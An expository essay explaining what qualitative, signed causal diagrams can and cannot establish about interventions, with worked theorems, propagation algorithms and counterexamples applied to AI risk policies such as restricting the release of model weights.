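# What signed causal models of AI risk can and cannot conclude about interventions

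## What a signed causal model is and what questions it is asked

A signed causal model is a diagram of causes and effects in which each arrow is marked plus, minus or "mixed", with no number attached. A plus on the arrow from smoking to lung cancer means that smoking makes lung cancer more likely, by an unspecified amount. Economists, ecologists, biologists and management scientists have drawn such diagrams for decades. People who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence also draw them, often to argue that some policy would make a catastrophe less likely. Whether the diagram supports that argument depends a good deal on exactly what they claim the policy would do.

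### Nodes, arrows and tables

The diagram represents a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node stands for a variable, something that can take different values. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second, so changing the first affects the second without going through any other variable in the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level and the igniter both have arrows into the flame, so they are the flame's parents, and the flame has an arrow into how well the meat cooks. A directed path is a route along which every arrow points forward, such as the one from gas knob to gas level to flame to meat. The graph is acyclic because no directed path leads from a variable back to itself. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the diagram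 includes. If the diagram left out the flame, the igniter would be a direct cause of how well the meat cooks.

A bare graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. A Bayesian network is an acyclic graph in which each node also has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. These tables grow quickly with the number of parents. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs eight probabilities, and one with ten such parents needs 1,024. A qualitative probabilistic network (QPN) keeps the arrows but replaces the tables with signs.

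The signs have an exact meaning. For yes-or-no variables, Wellman's *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (1986, online since 2013) defines a positive influence of *a* on *b* by the condition

Pr(*b* | *a*, *x*) ≥ Pr(*b* | not *a*, *x*) for every *x*,

where *x* is any combination of values of *b*'s other parents. A negative influence reverses the inequality. When variables come in degrees, the comparison is stochastic dominance: a higher value of the cause gives every threshold of the effect at least as high a chance of being exceeded.

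### What a sign leaves out

Under this definition, a plus does not specify the size of an effect. Because "≥" includes equality, there may be no effect at all. A plus also does not fix the starting level, and Wellman (1988) writes in *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty* that in a purely signed network "the absolute likelihood of any joint event is completely unconstrained". For example, with invented figures, a plus fits a cause that raises the chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, and also one that raises it from 1 percent to 90 percent. But the inequality must hold "for every *x*", so a cause that raises the chance of an accident in most settings and lowers it in one gets a mixed arrow instead of a plus.

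In *Loop analysis and qualitative modeling*, the philosopher of science James Justus (2006) orders what one can know about a link from least to most detailed: that two variables interact, which affects which, the sign of the effect, whether the effect keeps growing as the cause grows, whether it tapers off or accelerates, and finally the full equation. A signed graph falls partway along this order. Justus also warns against treating all the pluses in a diagram as equally strong, a natural mistake because they look alike.

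A signed causal model also needs a convention for missing arrows. Baez and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish two in *Motifs and Emergent Feedback in Labeled Graphs*. A missing arrow can mean that one variable has no direct effect on another, or only that no direct effect is known. QPNs use the first, stronger convention. Someone who sketches a risk diagram on a whiteboard may well be using the second, and the diagram won't show which one they used.

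### Where the idea comes from

In the 1940s, the economist Paul Samuelson asked what follows from knowing only the directions in which economic quantities affect one another. *Qualitative Economics and the Stability of Equilibrium* (Quirk and Ruppert, 1965) studied stability under the assumption that no quantitative information is available. In ecology, Richard Levins turned signed graphs into a method called loop analysis in 1974. According to Justus, he had long complained that it wasn't feasible to collect the data that large numerical ecosystem models needed. Michael Wellman, then a doctoral student in computer science at MIT, gave the signs a meaning in probability theory, and the journal article *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990) introduced qualitative probabilistic networks (QPNs) to a wider public. He wanted computer programs to plan with little data,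 for example in medicine, where the strength of a drug's effect varies from patient to patient but its direction mostly does not. People who model AI risk are in a similar or worse position, because they have no record of past AI catastrophes to count. New capabilities are also hard to predict, researchers understand AI models poorly, and companies have commercial reasons to disclose little, according to heise online's summary of the evidence, *AI Safety Report 2026*. Even so, two experts who assign very different probabilities to catastrophe may still agree on the direction of an effect.

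Signs have not replaced numbers, even in the field where QPNs were invented. *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Liu and Wellman, 1998, online since 2013) explains that if a problem might need numbers, a numerical model has to be built as a fallback, and then "one may as well use the precise model for everything". This objection is weaker in AI risk, where there is usually no trustworthy numerical model, but the lack of one does not make signs sufficient.

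### An example: restricting the release of model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy, and enough computing power, can run the model and alter it. Suppose that a developer or a government restricts the release of a powerful model's weights. Four arrows give a simplified picture of the consequences:

| From | To | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting release | Misuse | minus |
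| Restricting release | Concentration of control over AI | plus |
| Misuse | Catastrophe | plus |
| Concentration of control over AI | Catastrophe | plus |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for both arrows that leave the policy. Once weights are public, the developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what, and malicious users can remove its safeguards by further training. Restriction prevents this. The framework also says that open weights counter the concentration of AI capability in a few well-resourced firms, a benefit that restriction gives up. The two arrows into catastrophe are assumptions of the example.

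Signs multiply along a directed path, so restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe along the path through misuse and raises it along the path through concentration. Two paths from the same cause to the same effect form a trade-off when their signs are opposite. Liu and Wellman give an everyday example. A flu shot makes flu less likely and pain more likely, and both reduce well-being, so the signs do not determine whether to get the shot.

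Even these few arrows are open to dispute. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open release probably makes the market for applications built on AI models more competitive, but it is less certain whether it raises or lowers concentration among the firms that develop the models. Control over AI at that level arguably matters most for catastrophe, and there the plus sign on the arrow from restriction to concentration is a judgment rather than a finding. The arrow to misuse leaves out defenders, who, as Tse and colleagues note, also run open-weight models on their own machines to look for software vulnerabilities and respond to attacks. A fuller diagram would add a path from restriction to catastrophe through weaker defence.

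### Intervening and observing

When air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls and a storm soon arrives. A low reading is good evidence of a storm, but forcing the mercury down by hand does not cause one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used this case in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* retells it as an example of a regularity without causation, because the drop in air pressure causes both the falling mercury and the storm.

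Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, this is represented by deleting the arrows that point into the variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes Pr(*Y* | *X* = *x*) for the probability of *Y* after observing that *X* is *x*, and Pr(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) for the probability of *Y* after setting *X* to *x*. In the barometer example, a storm is likely when a low reading is observed, but forcing the reading low doesn't change the probability of a storm.

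Comparisons of open and closed AI models can mislead in the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers of frontier closed models have recently rated them "High" risk for cyber and biological misuse. Closed weights and dangerous capabilities thus tend to occur together. But capability contributes to the danger and also gives developers a reason to keep the weights closed, so this correlation does not show that closing the weights creates the danger. The question about the intervention is how the danger from the same model, with its capability unchanged, would differ if its weights were released rather than withheld.

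Questions about evidence and intervention are particularly easy to confuse when using signs, because a QPN's signs also work backwards when the question is about evidence. If one variable positively influences another, observing a high value of the effect makes a high value of the cause more likely. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (2012) lists this symmetry among the properties that let an algorithm trace what an observation implies for the rest of a network. An intervention's effects, however, run only forward along the arrows. For example, news of widespread misuse may be evidence that somebody released a model's weights, but suppressing the misuse by other means does not undo the release.

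Wellman's planning networks avoid the confusion because they represent an action, such as the dose of a heart drug, as a decision variable with no arrows into it. There are no incoming arrows to delete, so observing the variable is equivalent to setting it. This holds for "restricting release" in the example as long as the diagram leaves out no common cause. Model capability would be such a cause if the data came from developers' own choices.

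### Five conclusions about an intervention

Someone who uses a signed diagram to support a policy may want to conclude that an intervention has no effect on some outcome, changes it in a given direction, works better than another intervention, has an effect of a given size, or has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. These claims need different evidence, but people move between them without noticing.

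"No effect" can be true for two reasons. There may be no directed path from the intervention to the outcome, which can be read from the arrows alone if a missing arrow means no direct effect. Or there may be two paths whose effects cancel exactly, a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as one where the probabilities are "just so". In the running example, restriction would leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged only if the added danger from concentration equaled the danger removed from misuse, which signs alone cannot establish.

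Signs seem best suited to claims about direction, such as the claim that restricting release lowers, or raises, the chance of catastrophe. In the example, such a claim concerns the net effect through both paths, which the sign of one path does not determine. Direction is also a separate question from size when working from data. *Sign Identifiability of Causal Effects in Stationary Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2026) derives graphical conditions under which the data determine the sign of an arrow, a narrower aim than recovering its strength.

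Comparisons between interventions come up whenever money or political attention is limited. Suppose that restricting release and strengthening society's defences against cyberattacks both lower the chance of catastrophe. Correct minus signs for both policies do not show which lowers it more. A reliable ranking of the two effects might be enough, without exact figures, but a ranking is already information about magnitude.

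A claim about size states the starting probability and how much it changes. People who agree on every sign can still disagree widely about size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the removal of safeguards from open-weight models as a real route to misuse, but acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to do it. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the largest frontier models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The size of an effect can also depend on the time period. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that gap persists, withholding one model's weights may delay a given kind of misuse by months rather than prevent it permanently, though the arrow from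 restriction to misuse has a minus sign in either case.

Whether a policy is worth adopting depends on everything it changes that people care about, weighed on a common scale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for "rigorous cost-benefit analysis" in decisions about releasing weights, and rejects any commitment to release them regardless of risk. Such analysis usually requires numbers. Wellman designed his networks for the exception, where one plan is at least as good as another in every respect and can be ranked without measuring the differences.

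His early paper works through a medical case in which a patient may have a disease. A treatment makes a cure more likely but can have side effects, and a test for the disease also carries risks. A naive program would list eight strategies, including testing the patient and then withholding treatment whatever the result. This strategy is worse than doing nothing, however common the disease is, because the patient runs the risk of the test and gains nothing from it. Wellman eliminates five of the eight strategies with arguments like this one. The three that remain are to do nothing, to treat without testing, and to test and treat only if the result is positive. Choosing among them requires probabilities and a judgment of how bad the side effects are compared with the disease.

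## Theorems: when signs alone fix the direction of an intervention's effect

If every directed path from a policy to an outcome has a plus sign, the policy never makes the outcome less likely. Michael Wellman proved the core of this result in 1990, and epidemiologists have since extended it within the theory of causal graphs. The result requires no numbers, but each arrow must meet a strict definition. Most misuses of signed diagrams start with an arrow that doesn't meet that definition.

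### What a plus means when variables come in degrees

The inequality that defines a plus for yes-or-no variables compares the effect's probability with and without the cause. Many variables in risk diagrams come in degrees instead, such as a model's capability or the concentration of an industry. Carter (2022), in *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks*, gives the general definition. Write *F*(*y* | *a*, *x*) for the probability that the effect *Y* is at most *y* when the cause has the value *a* and *Y*'s other parents have the values *x*. The influence is positive if

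*F*(*y* | *a*′, *x*) ≤ *F*(*y* | *a*, *x*) for every *a*′ > *a*, every *y* and every *x*.

A smaller *F* leaves more probability above *y*, so the inequality expresses stochastic dominance. Carter works with two variables that each take the values 1, 2 and 3, and his probabilities imply the following:

| Value of *X* | Chance that *Y* exceeds 1 | Chance that *Y* exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 23% |
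| 2 | 63% | 25% |
| 3 | 73% | 36% |

Both columns rise from top to bottom, so *X* positively influences *Y*. If the last entry were 20 percent instead of 36, the influence would no longer be positive, even though the average of *Y* would still go up with every step of *X*.

The words "every *x*" are the strictest part of the definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside audits of AI developers cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 4 to 2 percent where the auditors are competent, but raise it from 4 to 5 percent where they are not, because a clean report makes the developer less careful. If nine auditors in ten are competent, audits lower the average risk to 2.3 percent, but the arrow from audits to accidents is still mixed because audits raise the risk in some cases.

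The average effect of audits depends on today's supply of auditors. If more than two-thirds of them were incompetent, the same audits would raise the risk. A sign that holds in every context would still hold after such a change because, as *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* points out, it holds for any probability distribution over the other parents. That matters for AI risk, where people mostly want to reason about circumstances that have not arisen yet. Requiring the sign to hold in every context also makes chains of inference possible. Wellman (1987), in *Probabilistic Semantics for Qualitative Influences*, showed that stochastic dominance in all contexts is sufficient for combining influences along a chain and, under a few basic requirements, necessary.

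A modeler who wants to keep the audit arrow can attach a condition to its sign. Wellman's notation allows "minus, given competent auditors", which leaves the sign unspecified when auditors are not competent. Conclusions further along the path then depend on the same condition.

### Signs along a path and across paths

Multiplying the signs of a path's arrows gives the sign of the path, and adding the signs of several paths between the same two variables gives their joint sign. The sign 0 means no influence, and "?" means a mixed influence.

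| Two signs | Multiplied along a path | Added across paths |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| + and − | − | ? |
| − and − | + | − |
| 0 and + | 0 | + |
| 0 and − | 0 | − |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ? and + | ? | ? |
| ? and − | ? | ? |
| ? and 0 | 0 | ? |
| ? and ? | ? | ? |

The multiplication column comes from a short piece of algebra. Take a chain of yes-or-no variables *A* → *B* → *C*, where *A* affects *C* only through *B*, and hold all other parents fixed. *C* can happen with *B* or without it, so

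Pr(*C* | *A*) = Pr(*C* | *B*) Pr(*B* | *A*) + Pr(*C* | not *B*) [1 − Pr(*B* | *A*)].

Collecting the terms that contain Pr(*B* | *A*) gives

Pr(*C* | *A*) = Pr(*C* | not *B*) + Pr(*B* | *A*) [Pr(*C* | *B*) − Pr(*C* | not *B*)].

The same equation holds with "not *A*" in place of *A*. Subtracting it leaves

Pr(*C* | *A*) − Pr(*C* | not *A*) = [Pr(*B* | *A*) − Pr(*B* | not *A*)] × [Pr(*C* | *B*) − Pr(*C* | not *B*)].

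The effect of *A* on *C* is the effect of *A* on *B* times the effect of *B* on *C*. In a made-up example, if *A* raises the chance of *B* by 30 percentage points and *B* raises the chance of *C* by 20 points, then *A* raises the chance of *C* by 6 points. The effect of *A* on *C* is therefore positive when the other two effects are both positive or both negative.

Effects also shrink along a path, because they multiply and no single effect can exceed 1 (100 percentage points). If each of five arrows in a row has an effect of 50 percentage points, which is very strong, their combined effect is only about 3 percentage points. A long chain of positive arrows is still positive, however small its overall effect.

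The derivation relies on *A* having no other route to *C*. If there is also a direct arrow from *A* to *C*, the total effect is the sum of two terms. One is the effect of *A* on *B* times the effect of *B* on *C* when *A* is present. The other is the direct effect of *A* on *C*, averaged over the distribution *B* has without *A*. If all three arrows are positive, both terms are at least zero, and so is their sum. The first term requires the clause about other parents, because the arrow from *B* to *C* must stay positive when *A*, another parent of *C*, is present. When the two terms have opposite signs, the sign of the total depends on their sizes, which is why plus and minus add up to "?".

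For variables with more than two values, the product formula no longer applies, but the sign rule does. The proof uses a lemma that VanderWeele and Robins (2009) state in a general form in *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*. By this lemma, if a variable's distribution shifts upward in the sense of stochastic dominance, the average of any non-decreasing function of that variable rises or stays the same. In the chain, the chance that *C* exceeds a given threshold is a non-decreasing function of *B*, because the arrow from *B* to *C* is positive. Raising *A* shifts *B* upward, so the average chance that *C* exceeds the threshold cannot fall.

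### Tracing an intervention through a graph

Wellman's method removes variables from the graph one at a time and reconnects the loose arrows, until only the intervention and the outcome remain. *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 1993) replaced it with a procedure that leaves the graph intact and finds a sign for every variable in one run. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues, 2013) gives this procedure in a few lines of pseudocode.

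Every variable starts with the sign 0. The algorithm gives the starting variable a plus, then sends each neighbour a message, which is the variable's sign multiplied by the sign of the connecting arrow. It adds the message to the neighbour's current sign. If that changes the neighbour's sign, the algorithm continues from that neighbour; otherwise it stops on that route.

Take the example of restricting model weights again, without the path through concentration of control over AI but with the removal of a model's safeguards as a separate variable. Restricting release has minus arrows to safeguard removal and to misuse. Safeguard removal has a plus arrow to misuse, and misuse has one to catastrophe. The algorithm runs as follows:

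| Step | Message travels | Message | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | into restricting release, from outside | + | 0 | + |
| 2 | from restricting release to safeguard removal | + × − = − | 0 | − |
| 3 | from safeguard removal to misuse | − × + = − | 0 | − |
| 4 | from misuse to catastrophe | − × + = − | 0 | − |
| 5 | from restricting release to misuse | + × − = − | − | − (no change, stop) |

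Catastrophe ends up with a minus sign, so on this graph restriction never raises the chance of catastrophe. If the graph also included the path through concentration, catastrophe would receive a plus as well, and its sign would become "?".

The algorithm is fast because each variable's sign can change at most twice, first from 0 to plus, minus or "?", and then only to "?". It therefore visits each variable at most twice and, as *From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) notes, halts in polynomial time. For an intervention, where messages travel only forward, the number of messages is at most twice the number of arrows. Listing every path can take far longer. For example, a chain of twenty diamonds, each with two routes from top to bottom, has 80 arrows and more than a million directed paths, but the algorithm needs at most 160 messages.

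### The soundness result

The underlying theorem, from VanderWeele and Robins, has two conditions. The first is that every directed path from *A* to *Y* is positive, meaning that its signs multiply to a plus. The second is that a set of variables *X*, none of them affected by *A*, blocks every back-door path from *A* to *Y*, which is a path that begins with an arrow into *A*, such as one through a common cause. If both hold, Pr(*Y* > *y* | *a*, *x*) never falls as *a* rises, for any threshold *y*. VanderWeele and Robins present this as a generalization of theorems by Wellman and by Druzdzel and Henrion.

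An intervention on *A* deletes the arrows into *A*, which removes the back-door paths between *A* and *Y*. Setting *A* to a higher value therefore never lowers the distribution of *Y* if every directed path from *A* to *Y* is positive, and never raises it if every such path is negative.

The condition applies only to arrows on a directed path from the intervention to the outcome. The others can be mixed, unsigned or disputed. In a diagram with forty arrows, a claim about one policy may depend on six of them, and two people who agree on those six can ignore their disagreements about the rest. But the condition covers every directed path, including paths that nobody drew. Even if every arrow in the diagram is correctly marked plus, the signs don't fix the direction of the effect if the diagram omits an arrow on a negative path.

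The guarantee also lets analysts test the signs where data exist. If the paths are all positive and the analyst has adjusted for the right variables, *Y* should rise with *A* or stay level in the data. If *Y* clearly falls, something in the diagram is wrong. VanderWeele and Robins develop such a test for smoking, high cholesterol and cardiovascular disease, where the suspected error is an unmeasured common cause of high cholesterol and cardiovascular disease. No such data exist for AI catastrophe itself, but experiments are possible for some arrows earlier in the diagram.

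### Why an intervention needs only the forward direction

Druzdzel and Henrion designed their algorithm for observations, which are more complicated than interventions because they can change beliefs about causes as well as effects. In an earlier study, *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (1990), Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about Harry, who starts to sneeze in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold, or a cat may have set off an allergy. Then he notices small paw prints on the furniture.

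The paw prints suggest a cat, which is diagnostic inference, from effect to cause. A cat makes an allergic reaction more likely, which is predictive inference, from cause to effect. Because an allergy would explain the sneezing, a cold becomes less likely. Henrion and Druzdzel call this last step intercausal inference, which connects two causes that are independent until someone observes their common effect.

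If someone carries a cat into the house, paw prints, an allergic reaction and sneezing all become more likely, but Harry's chance of having a cold doesn't change. Only predictive inference applies to an intervention, because the intervention overrides the variable's own causes and nobody has yet observed its effects. Multiplying the signs along each path that follows the arrows, then adding the results across paths, is enough to find the sign of an effect.

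Forward propagation also avoids a technical error, because it never reads an arrow backwards. Carter shows that a plus sign may not hold in the backward direction unless both variables are yes-or-no, and that much of the literature on QPNs assumed otherwise. Forward propagation becomes unsafe, however, when an analyst studies an intervention only among cases selected by their outcome, such as incidents serious enough to reach the newspapers. That selection is an observation, so it reintroduces intercausal inference.

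### Every case, the distribution or the average

"Seat belts reduce deaths" can mean that no one dies because of a belt, that a crash is less likely to be fatal with a belt, or that belts lower some average measure of injury. VanderWeele and Robins define the first two readings exactly.

They write the effect *Y* as a function of its parents and a random term for everything else about the individual case. *A* has a positive monotonic effect on *Y* if raising *A* never lowers *Y*, whatever the values of the other parents and the random term. This is the reading for every individual. Seat belts fail this condition because a belt occasionally traps a driver in a burning car. A weak monotonic effect requires only that raising *A* never lowers the chance that *Y* exceeds any given threshold, for all values of the other parents. For a direct cause, this reading in distribution coincides with Wellman's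 positive influence. The individual version implies the distributional one, but not the reverse.

For most policy questions, the distributional version is the right one. People who want fewer road deaths can accept that a seat belt occasionally kills someone. Data can never confirm the individual version, because no crash can be observed both with the belt on and with it off. Researchers can check the distributional version if they can observe all the variables in the graph.

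Both versions chain. The individual version chains because a never-decreasing function of a never-decreasing function never decreases, and the distributional version chains by the lemma about averages. The third reading, on which a plus means only that the average of *Y* does not fall, does not chain in general. It does chain for yes-or-no variables, because their average is the probability of "yes".

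This matters because researchers usually report averages from experiments and regressions. Suppose a training method lowers a model's average score for harmful behaviour. That does not justify a minus arrow in a signed causal model, since the method might make rare extreme scores more common while lowering the ordinary ones. If catastrophe depends on the extremes, the minus sign could be wrong. To justify it, researchers would have to report the whole distribution of scores under more than one set of conditions.

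### No path, no effect

Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, a guide to common mistakes in epidemiology, stress that drawing no directed path from a policy to an outcome makes a strong claim. It means that the policy has no effect on the outcome for any individual, not merely that gains and losses balance out. Including an arrow is a much weaker claim, although people tend to worry about the arrows they include. An arrow means only that the person drawing the graph suspects a direct effect on at least one individual, or is unwilling to assume that there is none.

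Similarly, plus signs can show that a policy never lowers the chance of an outcome, but since a plus allows an effect of zero, the policy may achieve nothing. Concluding that it raises the chance requires an additional assumption that the signs do not contain. For yes-or-no variables, it is enough that all directed paths are positive and that, on at least one of them, every arrow has some real effect in every setting. This assumption still involves no numbers, and people would accept it in many diagrams.

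### Ruling out an option

Signs can also rule out a plan without showing which of the remaining plans is best. Wellman does this with stochastic dominance between plans. One plan dominates another if, for every possible outcome, the second is at least as likely to end in that outcome or a worse one. In his medical example, doing nothing therefore dominates testing without treating, and treating everyone without a test dominates testing everyone and treating them regardless of the result.

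However, comparing plans in pairs doesn't catch every bad one. For example, treating only patients who test *negative* is a bad plan, but no single alternative beats it in all circumstances. If the test misses most cases of the disease and the treatment is almost harmless, this plan does better than treating only those who test positive.

Wellman rules out treating only the patients who test negative by comparing that plan with treating patients at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test comes back negative for 20 of 100 sick patients and 90 of 100 healthy ones. Treating the negatives then means treating 20 of the sick and 90 of the healthy. Treating each patient with a probability of 20 percent, without testing, would on average also treat 20 of the sick, but only 20 of the healthy. The cures stay the same, fewer healthy people suffer side effects, and nobody runs the risk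 of the test. Random treatment can't do better on average than the better of treating everyone and treating no one, so one of those two plans is always at least as good as treating the negatives. Which one it is depends on the numbers, but the argument against treating the negatives requires only that a negative result be more common among the healthy.

The same reasoning works on a causal graph. One can represent the choice between two policies as a yes-or-no variable, "adopt the first rather than the second", and put a sign on each arrow that leaves it. The soundness result guarantees that the first policy is at least as good as the second if every path from this variable to the outcome is favourable. In practice, this works best when the policies differ in only one component.

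For example, a developer that evaluates a model for dangerous capabilities and then releases it whatever the result is like the doctor who tests but never treats. If the evaluation affected nothing except the decision to release, releasing without it would be at least as good and cheaper. But an evaluation may also warn people who defend computer networks, or give a regulator grounds to act. One such path with a favourable sign blocks the argument. Dominance arguments are sound when they apply, but they don't apply when each option has some advantage over the other, as is usual in disputes about AI policy.

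### Why signs do not rank policies

Suppose that two policies, *P* and *Q*, each have a minus arrow to catastrophe, and that *P* lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 4 percent while *Q* lowers it from 10 to 9. If we swap these numbers, *Q* becomes the better policy, but every sign in the graph stays the same. The same swap is possible for any numbers that fit the signs, so the signs alone cannot show which policy is better.

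Wellman describes a sign as a partial order, which shows how much the signs leave open. A yes-or-no effect with three yes-or-no causes has eight conditional probabilities, one for each combination of the causes. If all three arrows are positive, adding a cause never lowers the probability. This orders 19 of the 28 pairs of probabilities. The signs don't order the other nine, which include every comparison between two causes each acting alone, the kind that someone choosing between two policies wants to make.

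A few rankings do follow. Adopting both *P* and *Q* is at least as good for this outcome as adopting either alone, since it only adds a helpful cause. On a simple chain *A* → *B* → *C* of yes-or-no variables, switching *B* on changes the chance of *C* at least as much as switching *A* on, because the effect of *A* on *C* is the effect of *B* on *C* times a factor no larger than 1. This second result compares complete control of *B* with complete control of *A*, so it does not necessarily favour policies close to the catastrophe over policies far upstream. A government may be able to set *A* but only nudge *B*. The ranking can also fail if *A* has a second path to *C*.

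A plus sign on a link does not fix the size of the effect, and a path of several plus links widens the range of possible sizes. Two links of 1 percentage point each combine into an effect of 0.01 percentage points, while two links of 90 percentage points each combine into an effect of 81.

### Checking whether a numerical model obeys its signs

Even with a full numerical model, it is hard to check that the output moves in the right direction, so such a model does not easily replace judging signs by hand. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* examines whether higher values of the observed variables always shift the output's distribution upward. A single pair of observations that violates this condition is enough to refute it, but the number of possible pairs grows exponentially with the number of observed variables. Even confirming that a given pair violates the condition requires computing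 exact probabilities in the network, which is intractable in general. The problem is complete for the class coNP^PP, which combines these two layers of difficulty. It remains coNP-complete for polytrees, graphs in which at most one route connects any two variables.

For a practical method, they went back to signs. They read the sign of each arrow off the probability tables and combine the signs with the two operations, which takes polynomial time. A resulting plus or minus is always correct, but a "?" leaves the direction of the effect open. In one small example, the sign is "?" because a cause raises the probability of the output in one setting of a hidden variable and lowers it in the other. But the hidden variable's probability always lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and this rough bound is enough to show that the net effect is positive. Within it, the output has a probability of 0.67 to 0.69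 with the cause and 0.47 to 0.57 without it.

They tried the method on a network that estimates how far a patient's oesophageal cancer has advanced. Gastroenterologists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute helped build the network, and it found the right stage for about 85 percent of 156 real patients. For 21 of its test results, medical knowledge implied that a worse result should point to a more advanced cancer. The sign check confirmed this for 19 of them. It returned "?" for the other two, and closer inspection showed that the network did break the expected pattern there. The violation also explained why the network had done badly on a particular group of patients.

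Both unresolved signs in that network led to real mistakes, although experts had built the model carefully. Two cases are too few to show how often this would happen elsewhere. The check also concerned observations, since it ran from test results back to the disease, and it started from probability tables. Someone drawing a signed diagram of AI catastrophe has no such tables to read the signs from, and has to judge for each arrow whether its sign holds whatever values the other parents take.

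## Counterexamples: how correct signs can yield a wrong conclusion

Someone can give every arrow in a diagram a sign that is correct in an ordinary sense and still reach the wrong conclusion about a policy. A plus may hold only on average, in one direction, in the available data or in today's circumstances. The soundness result requires the sign to hold for the whole distribution, forward along the arrow, under intervention and for all values of the other parents. Each way of falling short has a counterexample small enough to check by hand.

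### Average effects do not chain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every AI developer works at safety level 1. A new policy then gives each developer a 60 percent chance of moving to level 0 and a 40 percent chance of moving to level 3. The chance of a good outcome, such as a year without a serious accident, is 0 at level 0, 50 percent at level 1 and 55 percent at level 3. The policy raises the average safety level from 1 to 1.2, and a higher level never makes a good outcome less likely. But the policy cuts the chance of a good outcome from 50 percent to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 22 percent.

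The plus sign on the arrow from safety to the outcome is correct, but the one on the arrow from the policy to safety is not. The policy lowers the chance of exceeding safety level 0 from 100 to 40 percent and raises the chances of exceeding levels 1 and 2 from 0 to 40 percent each. Average safety is the sum of these three chances, so it rises, with two gains of 40 percentage points outweighing a loss of 60. The expected outcome still falls, because moving from level 0 to level 1 adds 50 points to the outcome, while all further increases in safety add only 5 in total.

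Stochastic dominance rules this case out, because under it the policy can't lower the chance of reaching any safety threshold. The policy would also help if every extra level of safety added the same amount to the chance of a good outcome, because then only the average level would matter. At 15 percentage points per level, the policy would raise the chance from 15 to 18 percent. Safety measures with diminishing returns don't meet this assumption.

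Yes-or-no variables have only one threshold, but averages can still mislead when they combine different kinds of cases. In another invented example, a subsidy pays AI companies to test their models thoroughly. Half of the companies are careless. The subsidy raises their chance of testing by 60 points, but testing lowers their chance of a safe release by 10 points because a clean result makes them overconfident. The other half are careful. Testing raises their chance of a safe release by 30 points, but the subsidy doesn't change how much they test. On average, the subsidy raises the chance of testing by 30 points and testing raises the chance of a safe release by 10 points. Multiplying these averages suggests that the subsidy raises the chance of a safe release by 3 points. It actually lowers it by 3 points, because it increases testing only at the careless companies, where testing does harm.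 Avoiding this error requires each sign to hold separately for careless and careful companies.

### Reading an arrow backwards

A correlation has no direction, so it is tempting to assume that if *X* positively influences *Y*, then *Y* positively influences *X*. Carter disproves this with the following joint probabilities:

| | *Y* = 1 | *Y* = 2 | *Y* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
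| *X* = 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| *X* = 3 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the percentages that illustrated stochastic dominance earlier, so *X* positively influences *Y*. Dividing each column by its total gives the distribution of *X* for each value of *Y*:

| Value of *Y* | Chance that *X* exceeds 1 | Chance that *X* exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 33% |
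| 3 | 73% | 36% |

The chance that *X* exceeds 1 falls from 83 to 73 percent when *Y* goes from 2 to 3, so *Y* does not positively influence *X*. The average of *X* also falls, from 2.17 to 2.09. This happens because *Y* is more likely to be 3 than 2 when *X* is 1 (the top row of the joint table), so seeing a 3 instead of a 2 is evidence for the lowest value of *X*. Stochastic dominance allows this because it constrains only the total probability above each threshold.

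The sign would hold in both directions under a stricter condition, the monotone likelihood ratio property. It requires that

Pr(*x*, *y*) Pr(*x*′, *y*′) ≥ Pr(*x*, *y*′) Pr(*x*′, *y*) for every *x* > *x*′ and *y* > *y*′.

Swapping *X* and *Y* leaves the condition unchanged. A yes-or-no variable has only one pair of values to compare, so for two such variables the condition is equivalent to positive influence and the problem does not arise. Carter's table violates the condition. When *X* takes the values 3 and 1 and *Y* takes the values 3 and 2, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0075.

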